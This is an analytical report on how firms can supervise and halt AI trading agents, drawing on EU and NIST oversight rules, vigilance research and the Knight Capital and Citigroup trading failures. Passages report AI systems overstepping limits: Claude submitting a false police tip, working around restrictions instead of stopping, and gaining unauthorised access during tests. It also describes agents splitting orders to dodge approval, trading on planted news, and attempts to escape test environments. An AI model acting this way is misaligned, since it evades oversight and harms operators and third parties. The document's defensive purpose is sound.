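The overlays and the Cyber AI Profile are mainly about security. NIST put both on the programme of a workshop in January 2026. An unsigned tracker, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, listed the overlays for generative and agentic AI as expected in the second half of the year, with no specific date. Crowell, another law firm, warned in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark for diligence. Voluntary guidance can end up mattering in court, although law firms profit from such warnings. The draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released on 9 November is also about security, and would help a firm list the ways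 an outsider might manipulate its agent.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the most useful of these documents for someone writing halt criteria. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices call for a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically, and for ways to block or terminate an agent rapidly. Manage 2.4 is less specific on both points. The agencies also say organisations should score the severity of incidents, although they list severity scores as an area for future work.

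The agencies' definition of a "control incident" is too narrow to serve as a trading desk's halt criterion. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, such as unauthorised financial transactions. It would probably cover an agent that split a $50,000 order into ten small ones to avoid asking for approval, but not one that misread prices and bought the wrong shares within its limits, though that mistake might lose more money. It also wouldn't cover a purchase the agent was tricked into by text planted in a news story, because the agencies would class that purchase as instructed. The desk would need to stop the agent in all three cases.

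Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies also warn against relying solely on other AI systems for monitoring, and ask executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart. The second recommendation suits restarting a trading agent much better than stopping it, because the agent would keep trading while someone looked for an executive.

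NIST has not yet settled who must act when an incident involves several companies. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as needing clarification. If a model update made the trading agent misbehave, the developer might know the cause while only the trading firm could see the orders. Until NIST settles the question, the firm's contract with the developer would have to specify who must notify whom, and how quickly.

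The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed an "agentic profile" that extends the NIST framework to agents. A firm can borrow controls from this proposal, but following it isn't the same as following NIST guidance.

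## Testing whether a person can supervise the agent at all

A firm can name a supervisor, train that person and install a stop button, and still have nobody able to catch the agent's mistakes. Critics of the AI Act blame the law, which they read as written for a tool used with a person watching. Defenders reply that the Act never asked anyone to check every action. The text better supports the defenders, but whether a trading desk's supervisor can catch mistakes depends on how long a review takes and how reliably people notice rare faults. A firm can measure both.

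### The supervised-tool argument

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes an AI system has clear bounds and fairly stable risks once a firm deploys it. An agent adapts as it works, so neither assumption holds for long. They also call it naive to assume that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, or that halting and reversing its actions is technically feasible.

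Their opening example is an office vending machine that Anthropic gave Claude to run for about a month in 2025. The business lost money, and no single sale was to blame. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Someone approving the sales one by one might have let most of them through, because each discount looks harmless on its own. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. It then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5.

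Applied to trading, the argument rests on four premises, each with some support in the wording of Article 14 and the NIST framework.

| Premise | Article 14 | NIST framework | The invented account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is present | People can oversee the system "during the period in which they are in use" | Map 3.5 calls for a human oversight process | One supervisor covers the whole session, including lunch |
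| Outputs arrive one at a time | Overseers can interpret "the high-risk AI system's output" | Map 2.2 covers how people may use and oversee "system output" | 2,000 orders a day, many of them parts of one strategy |
| There is time to judge them | Overseers can decide not to use the system "in any particular situation" | Map 2.2 calls for enough information to help people decide and act | A new order every 11.7 seconds |
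| They can be reversed | Overseers can "disregard, override or reverse" an output | Manage 4.1 includes override and recovery | After a fill, only another trade can undo the position |

The argument is strongest on time. Neither text sets a minimum time for deciding, and a right to decide is worth little to someone who has 11.7 seconds to use it. The point about single outputs is weaker, because lawyers routinely use a singular noun for a continuing series of things. The point about reversal falls between the two, because reversal is usually possible but may be expensive.

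Gardhouse and colleagues add that a kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent meets new situations. This is less of a problem in trading, because the trigger can be the result of a failure instead of its cause. A limit on position size would stop an agent that had misread a price series, believed a planted news story or hit a software bug, even if nobody had foreseen the problem. It wouldn't stop an agent whose bad trades left every position at a normal size.

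They seem to understate the deployer's duties when they conclude that a provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer doesn't have to carry them out. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures. That phrase makes little sense unless lawmakers expected deployers to implement those measures.

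Gardhouse and colleagues argue more convincingly that overseers may lack information. A company that builds a high-risk agent on someone else's language model has to help overseers understand the agent's limitations, but the Act doesn't make the model's developer disclose enough for the company to do so. A supervisor may therefore be watching an agent that even the company only partly understands.

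### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a supervisor needs two minutes to review an order carefully, checking the prices the model received, the shares the account already holds and the reason the agent gave. Reviewing 2,000 orders would take 4,000 minutes. A trading session lasts 390 minutes, so the firm would need at least eleven reviewers, even if none of them took a break. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1.1 million a year, or 11% of the account, and the agent would have to earn that much extra to pay for them.

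One person would fall behind almost immediately. In the first hour, the agent would produce about 308 orders and the reviewer would clear 30. The last order in the queue would then wait more than nine hours for review, which is longer than the six-and-a-half-hour trading session.

Even a two-minute wait changes the trade. A share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves by about 14 cents per $100 in two minutes. Some orders to buy at $100 or less would no longer fill, and others would fill because the price had dropped on news the model hadn't received.

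Alternatively, one reviewer could keep up by spending 11.7 seconds on each order. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes quick checks from slower judgements in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quick, while judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. Confirming that an order is for 50 shares is also quick, but software does it better than a person. The only reason to involve a person is to judge whether the account should buy those shares at all, which takes longer.

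A supervisor could also review a random sample of orders. One person spending two minutes on each order could check 195 in a session, just under 10% of the total. The sample would probably miss a single bad order, but if a fault affected 20 orders in a day, the sample would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. A reviewer who recognised 60% of the bad orders in the sample would catch the fault on roughly 70% of such days. Most of the orders would have filled by then, so sampling helps with recurring faults but wouldn't stop one from emptying the account in an afternoon.

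### Oversight without approval

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. The best evidence is its special rule for remote biometric identification, where lawmakers explicitly required people to confirm individual results. For other systems, the oversight duties increase with the system's risk and autonomy.

The Act's preamble also allows for software controls. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 14 Human Oversight* pairs the article with Recital 73, which refers to built-in operational constraints that the system itself cannot override. A pre-trade limit enforced outside the model fits that description.

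In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article from another law firm, describes an arrangement in which people decide whether to use a system and control only its aggregate behaviour. In its example, an AI system awards pay rises, and the overseer makes sure that the results stay within a defined level of parity without examining individual rises. In a trading account, the supervisor would similarly watch total exposure, losses and the rate of trading without approving any trades.

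The supervised-tool argument applies even less to the NIST framework, which leaves the form of oversight to the firm. Although Map 2.2 is worded as if the system were a tool, it doesn't call for anyone to approve individual actions.

Oversight in the aggregate is therefore a sound reading of the law. AESIA prefers a human in the loop, but its guide isn't binding. Article 14 still requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*, and proportionality can require more oversight as well as less. The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention calls for more formalised, robust and fail-safe oversight where automated processing is likely to create a high risk to people, and allows a lighter approach elsewhere. A firm can't use an agent's speed to justify weaker oversight, because speed is part of what makes the agent risky.

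The looser reading also assumes that a supervisor would notice when the aggregate went wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes at length. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge concluded that a person cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time and can only judge at some "meta level" whether they are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", and it is more or less the arrangement In Principle describes.

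### How well people watch machines

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, ran the classic experiment on sustained attention in the 1940s to find out why radar operators missed signals. His participants watched a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial one step per second. Twelve times in each half hour it took a double step, and they had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that.

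On Mackworth's dial, roughly one movement in 150 was a signal, a double step. At the same rate, the agent in the invented account would place 13 faulty orders a day. A trading screen is more interesting than the dial, which should help the supervisor. But the agent's mistakes should be harder to spot than the double steps, because they don't all look the same.

Giving people an automatic aid can make them less watchful. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its gauges, some of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer gave no prompt for a real event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the recommendation. The participants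 were students with no money at stake, so the exact rates won't carry over to a trading floor. An alarm system can still have this effect there, because a supervisor may stop looking for anything the alarms don't cover.

Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced readers were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%. The radiologists looked at one image at a time and had no queue to clear. Aviation research that the EDPS also cites suggests that time pressure makes this bias worse.

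Explanations don't reliably correct it. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS also describes, wrong advice about antidepressants did the most damage when it came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. A trading agent's one-line justification is that sort of explanation. The EDPS also recommends confidence scores, but the scores in Alpha Arena had no visible connection with results, so a firm would have to check its own agent's scores before showing them to anyone.

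Article 14 addresses these problems by requiring that overseers be made aware of automation bias. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a trading firm, the deployer controls much of that context: how many accounts one person watches, how long the shift lasts, and how many false alarms there are. More training about bias would have been a poor remedy at Citigroup in 2022, when a trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 warnings.

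The people in these experiments checked a dial, a gauge or a recommendation. Evidence about people overseeing AI agents is newer and mostly comes from programming. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. As people gained experience with the agent, they evidently moved from approving its actions to watching and stepping in. The figures don't show how many mistakes they missed. A trader also can't undo a filled order the way a programmer can usually restore the old version of a file.

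Supervisors also have to want to intervene. In 2025, the European Commission's research centre gave 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the agent's profits has a similar reason to let a strange but lucrative run of trades continue.

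Melanie Fink, a law professor at Leiden University, published a chapter on Article 14 in May 2026. According to the university's *Human in the loop* (2026), she judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Her research on public authorities describes officials who are formally accountable for a decision but lack the understanding or time to influence it, which sets them up for failure. She also says that people are not very good at checking an algorithm's output for accuracy, although they can give someone affected by a decision a proper hearing.

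That last strength is of little use on a trading desk. A person refused a benefit may have circumstances that only another person would understand, but a share order has no applicant to listen to. That leaves mostly the kind of checking that people do badly. People can still do useful work before the session starts, by setting limits and deciding what the agent may trade, and after something has gone wrong.

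### When nobody notices

A stop control has no effect until someone or something detects the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but the delays in detecting these actions are more worrying.

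Anthropic assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company then shut down the automated process and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip until then because the website had marked it as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

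Anthropic could evidently stop the process once it knew the process was running. In the invented account, the same 72 days would contain 49 complete trading sessions, enough for 98,000 orders worth $490 million. A kill function that worked in ten seconds would have made no practical difference to that total.

A trading firm should notice most errors sooner than this, because its broker reports the account's cash and holdings every day and someone can compare them with the firm's own records. The comparison reveals unrecorded trades and positions that shouldn't exist, but not trades that the agent recorded correctly and made for a bad reason, such as reading the price series backwards.

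The firm also can't count on the agent to stop and ask. Most of the behaviour in the report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. The EDPS had already identified as flawed the assumption that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built an explicit way to refer the decision to a person.

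Another case shows how a search can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. The company had already scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That scan missed the January incident because it left out a set of tests in which Claude also turned out to have had access.

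Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At two minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed about 150 years to review the flagged ones. At that scale, software has to do most of the reviewing. People still have to check that it is searching the right records, which is where the earlier search went wrong.

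Software can also stop an agent before a person has understood the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes using a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones, to detect a model's attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. If a trading account used the same sequence, a supervisor who took half an hour to respond would find that the agent had stopped instead of placing 154 more orders.

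### A trial for the supervisor

A firm can run a trial to find out what its supervisor is able to catch. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) provides a useful list of things to examine. As the EDPS presents the list, an effective overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role.

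The supervisor's means of intervening is the easiest to test. The supervisor presses the stop control in a simulated account, and someone times how long it takes until no open orders remain. To test whether the supervisor has enough information, the firm can show them the screen they would use in live trading and ask what the agent is trying to do. If they can describe individual orders but not the position the agent is building, the screen is showing them the wrong information.

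Freedom to override is harder to observe, because few managers admit to discouraging overrides. The EDPS describes a Polish system for sorting job seekers, used between 2014 and 2019, in which advisers had formal authority to change the result but had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A trading firm can check what happened after the last few false alarms and whether the supervisor's pay rises with the agent's profits.

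To measure how well the supervisor notices faults, the firm can run the planted-fault session already suggested for automation bias, but for a full 390 minutes. Mackworth's participants got noticeably worse after the first half hour, so a 20-minute session would overstate the supervisor's ability. The firm could spread six faults across the session at times the supervisor doesn't know, with at least one near the end. Some faults should consist entirely of orders within the pre-trade limits. For each fault, the firm records how long the simulated agent traded before the supervisor stopped it.

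Suppose the supervisor catches four of the six faults, after a median of 12 minutes. At its normal pace the agent would have sent about 62 orders in that time, worth $308,000. The other two faults would have run until the close. Six faults are too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. Ten such sessions with the same proportion caught would put it between about 53% and 78%, but they would take ten working days. The firm should record results separately for each type of fault. If supervisors repeatedly miss one type, the firm has to detect it with software or take away the agent's ability to cause it.

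A realistic trial would include the supervisor's other work, especially decisions that the agent refers to them. If the agent referred 5% of its orders, the supervisor would have 100 decisions to make a day. At two minutes each, these would take 200 of the session's 390 minutes, and nobody would be watching the rest of the account during that time.

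## Adopting the controls that trading rules already prescribe

While a supervisor reviews a referred decision, only software monitors the rest of the account. Securities law already specifies much of what that software must do. US brokers have had to check orders automatically since 2011, and EU investment firms have had to follow detailed rules on trading algorithms since 2018. Both sets of rules predate language models that can trade, but they apply however a program reaches its decisions. They are also more specific than Article 14 or the NIST framework. They list the kinds of limits a firm must have, and the EU rules set a deadline, in seconds, for alerts.

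### Who has to follow the rules

The main EU text is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which binds investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading. Trading counts as algorithmic when a computer automatically determines any part of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, the rules still apply when a trader approves each order, because the algorithm has set the order's terms. An agent that only points out investments to a person falls outside the rules, as long as no algorithm handles the resulting order.

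The briefing isn't binding, but it is based on the same articles as the 2017 text, which shows that supervisors still apply them. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the official UK version still contained the controls described below on 7 February 2026. ESMA also notes that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which leaves out AI trading, is due for review every year.

The US counterpart is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It applies to brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar trading venue. The invented account trades US shares through a broker, so the broker must run the required checks and the account's owner has no duty under the rule. Most retail users are in the same position. Robinhood, a US retail broker, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena,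 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*).

Those owners shouldn't rely on the broker's limits, because the rule exists to stop a broker's market access from endangering the broker, other traders and the markets. The agent could lose $2 million of the invented account's own money, with nothing borrowed, without endangering any of them.

The broker can't leave its controls to the company that built the agent. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, requires the controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticises firms in its *Market Access Rule* findings for relying on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. In the EU, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must likewise check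 their orders itself, separately from any checks the clients run.

Crypto is a large gap in these rules. The EU regulation covers financial instruments and the US rule covers securities, and bitcoin itself is generally neither. An agent that buys and sells bitcoin may therefore face no mandatory pre-trade limits under either rule, although EU rules can cover bitcoin derivatives. The agent's operator would have to adopt the controls voluntarily.

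### Limits, throttles, alerts and the kill function

Article 15 of the EU regulation requires several kinds of pre-trade limit. A price collar blocks orders priced too far from the market. Separate maximums apply to an order's value in money and its volume in shares, because an order for 50,000 shares at ten cents each is worth only $5,000 but could still be too large for the market in a small company's shares. A message limit caps how often the firm submits, changes or cancels orders. An agent stuck in a loop of placing and cancelling orders would hit this limit even if it never completed a trade or lost any money.

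Firms must count every order towards the limits as soon as they send it. Otherwise, the agent in the invented account could send 40 orders of $5,000 while a limit based on completed trades still counted its position as zero.

ESMA treats hard blocks, which a trader can't override, as compulsory, and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. It also suggests making soft blocks tedious to override, for instance by requiring the trader to enter the order's details again. That might slow down a careless person, but an AI agent can resend the details in a second. If an agent places the orders, its soft blocks have to go to a person, because otherwise they only add entries to a log.

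Article 15 lets a firm send an order that a hard block has stopped, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers must first verify it and a designated person must authorise it. An agent shouldn't be able to get round this procedure by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA expects firms to apply the limits to the original "parent" order, to each smaller "child" order, and to the running total of the child orders.

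The regulation's throttle comes closest of any rule in these texts to a compulsory halt criterion. It counts how many times a firm has applied an algorithmic strategy and, after a set number of repeated executions, automatically shuts off the trading system until a designated staff member re-enables it. Suppose each order in the invented account counted as one execution and the limit were 100. The agent would stop after about 19 and a half minutes and $500,000 of trading, and the supervisor would have to re-enable it roughly 20 times a day. A firm could set a higher limit, but that would let a faulty agent trade for longer.

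ESMA accepts that a firm may leave out the throttle if its strategies don't involve preset repeated execution, provided the firm justifies this in its annual self-assessment. A firm could use this as a loophole for a language-model agent by arguing that the agent makes a new decision each time and so never repeats a strategy. That would be a poor reason to drop the throttle, because the agent can still make the same wrong decision 100 times. Counting orders in the same direction, whatever reasons the agent gives for them, would avoid the question of whether it is repeating a strategy.

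Article 16 requires real-time monitoring throughout the hours when a firm sends orders, settling a question that Article 14 of the AI Act leaves open. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must monitor it. For the second role, ESMA says that the head of the same trading desk isn't independent enough and that an IT department lacks the power to challenge a trader. The invented account has only one supervisor, so it would not meet this requirement.

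Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, which in the invented account would usually be before the next order. Staff must then act "as soon as possible", so most of the reaction time has no fixed limit.

Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any or all trading venues. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order. A kill function also needs to stop the agent, because an agent that is still running could replace the cancelled orders. Article 14 of the same regulation requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm where appropriate, a policy on using the kill function, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. Firms must test these arrangements every year.

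The US rule covers much of the same ground in less detail.

| Control | EU Regulation 2017/589 | US Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order | Price, value and volume | Price and size |
| Repetition | Message limits, and a throttle that stays on until staff lift it | Controls against duplicate orders and excessive orders over a short period |
| Total exposure | Blocks on orders that threaten the firm's risk thresholds | Blocks on orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker |
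| Alerts | Within five seconds | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff |
| Kill function | Required | Not listed |
| Yearly check | Self-assessment and validation report | Review, plus certification by the chief executive |

Neither text sets the size of the limits, and the NIST framework doesn't either. But under both texts a firm must have limits, and a regulator can fine it for setting them carelessly. ESMA expects firms to document how they chose their limits, using quantitative data, and to record how often each limit triggers.

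The regulation requires firms to test that their systems can process twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. That margin suits AI agents badly. Qwen sped up about fortyfold between Alpha Arena contests. An operator whose agent could do the same would need a far larger margin, or a message limit that stopped the agent well before the operator's systems failed.

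### Knight Capital: a limit connected to nothing

The market access rule already applied to Knight Capital, a US broker, when its order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes many controls at the firm, none of which could stop the fault.

In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When customer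 orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started sending small orders and did not stop, because it no longer had a working count of the shares traded.

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

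After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades it couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Several sources fed the same account, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the positions were coming from.

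The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. It removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made the problem worse because flagged orders arriving at those servers now activated Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the router first and looking for the cause afterwards.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which it closed the positions.

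Comparing the number of shares the router sent out with the number customers had ordered would have revealed the fault. Knight's main checks came before the router, when the orders were still fine. ESMA's running total for child orders is aimed at this kind of loop. In the invented account, the last pre-trade limit should come after any software that splits the agent's orders, immediately before they go to the broker.

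Knight's compliance reviews had missed all this because they mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and didn't consider what would happen if the router itself failed. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks had mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't review its defences against wrong orders in general. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

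### Citigroup: 711 warnings and a missing limit

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field and created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces how much of the basket each control stopped.

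| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected others because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended others after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

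Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the basket, and it lost $48 million. The execution algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, which probably limited the damage as much as some of the controls did.

The trader had checked the size of the basket before sending it. But a price feed was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. A soft block on baskets above $100 million triggered, but because of the same missing data, it displayed only a message that the system couldn't find the basket's value.

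That message was one of 711 warnings in a single pop-up window. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override all the soft ones at once. A second window then correctly showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The hard blocks limited individual orders to $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a desk trying to sell $58 million of shares across hundreds of companies could still place a $1.9 billion order for one company's shares. No hard block applied to the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and the FCA concluded that it would have prevented the whole incident. A hard block based on each share's usual trading volume would also have cancelled the basket, but Citigroup had applied it only to orders that took a different route to the market.

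Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight of the orders. FINRA found a similar fault at some US brokers, which didn't make sure that temporary changes to their thresholds expired. Firms could easily fix this by setting an expiry date whenever they loosen a limit.

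Within six seconds of the basket reaching the execution system, the software had generated 284 alerts, one for each order. But the desk that normally watched for them had handed over its duties six minutes before the mistake because of staff leave. The replacement desk didn't escalate the alerts. It was calling other desks and checking newswires to find out why European shares were falling. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team sent an email about them 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

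The trader found the error at 9:07, after noticing the wrong position on a risk screen. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and another three minutes. The orders were live for almost 14 minutes, although the alerts had come about as fast as the five-second rule requires. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

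Citigroup afterwards cut the hard block on single orders to $250 million, returned the price control to 5%, and added a $4 billion hard block on the basket. The basket limit is still 69 times the sale the trader intended, so a basket entered at 50 times the intended size would pass it if each order stayed within the single-order limit. A limit based on what a desk normally trades would be tighter than one based on what the bank can survive. For the invented account, the normal order is $5,000, so even a $100,000 limit would be generous.

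### What trading firms have and published agents lack

Most professional firms now have the basic controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm.

Among the ten firms covered in the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the weaknesses were in the people and procedures around the controls. Some firms hadn't defined who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff didn't understand well how the controls worked. Simulation tests at some firms didn't appear to cover a wide range of market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some didn't understand well how the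 vendor had developed the algorithm. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms. Because all ten were established firms, these findings are poor evidence about what a start-up with a trading agent would do.

Wang and Saxena, two computer scientists at Texas A&M University, rated 15 trading-agent designs from academic papers and examined the code of the seven that had released it. No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None of the seven code releases enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the model. The EU regulation requires investment firms to be able to cancel orders immediately and to automatically block orders that threaten their risk thresholds, though it doesn't require a stop-loss. A firm that put one of these agents into live trading would have to build the cancellation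 and blocking controls itself.

TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision in its fastest configuration, while the EU allows five seconds for an alert.

Readers of the papers could also overestimate how much protection these systems have. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contains neither. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss figure is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report, and no part of the software acts on it.

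A control missing from a paper may exist in a private version. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so whoever connects one to a real account could add the controls then. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much of the code audit, in three separate runs that agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and an automatic search checked the code for order submission and risk limits. The finding that risk limits are missing therefore seems solid. It matters because people copy these designs. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

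### When every order is valid and the plan is wrong

An agent can do damage with orders that look normal, unlike the trades from Knight's router and Citigroup's basket, which were obviously abnormal in size. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case and GPT-5.6 Luna in 77% of cases, and each sale covered all or nearly all of the position. An order to sell 300 shares the account owns at the market price would pass every ordinary limit on price and size. Neither the EU regulation nor the US rule requires an agent to check a headline against a second source.

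The same thing can happen when an agent reinterprets its task. Suppose the owner of the invented account asks the agent to protect it against inflation, expecting a modest adjustment. The agent moves 90% of the money into ten oil companies, with $900,000 in each, which keeps every holding below a limit of 10% per company. The switch takes $9 million of sales and $9 million of purchases, which the agent finishes in less than two days at its normal pace.

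None of the pre-trade limits would stop this. The orders are the usual size, the prices are reasonable, and the agent sends no more messages than usual and borrows nothing. The throttle would interrupt the agent, but a supervisor who looked only at the latest orders would probably re-enable the agent. The kill function would work, but nobody would have a reason to use it. The firm should have a limit on each industry, which would catch this plan, but the agent could still go wrong in a way nobody had thought to limit.

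Human traders misunderstand instructions too, and firms deal with that partly by comparing a portfolio with its stated purpose. The FCA found that many firms already keep an inventory that describes each algorithm's objective and intended behaviour. For the invented account, the entry might read "a broad spread of US shares, with no industry above 25%". Someone who compared the holdings with that description at the end of the first day would find about half the account in oil, which is late but still before the agent has finished.

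The rules apply to an agent that edits its own strategy. Under Article 5, which the FCA reproduces in its handbook, a firm must establish clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. ESMA treats any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk as a material change, which firms must approve, record and retest. Its examples include new decision rules, changes to the kill function and retrained machine-learning components. A firm would be in breach if it let an agent rewrite its own decision rules and trade on them untested.

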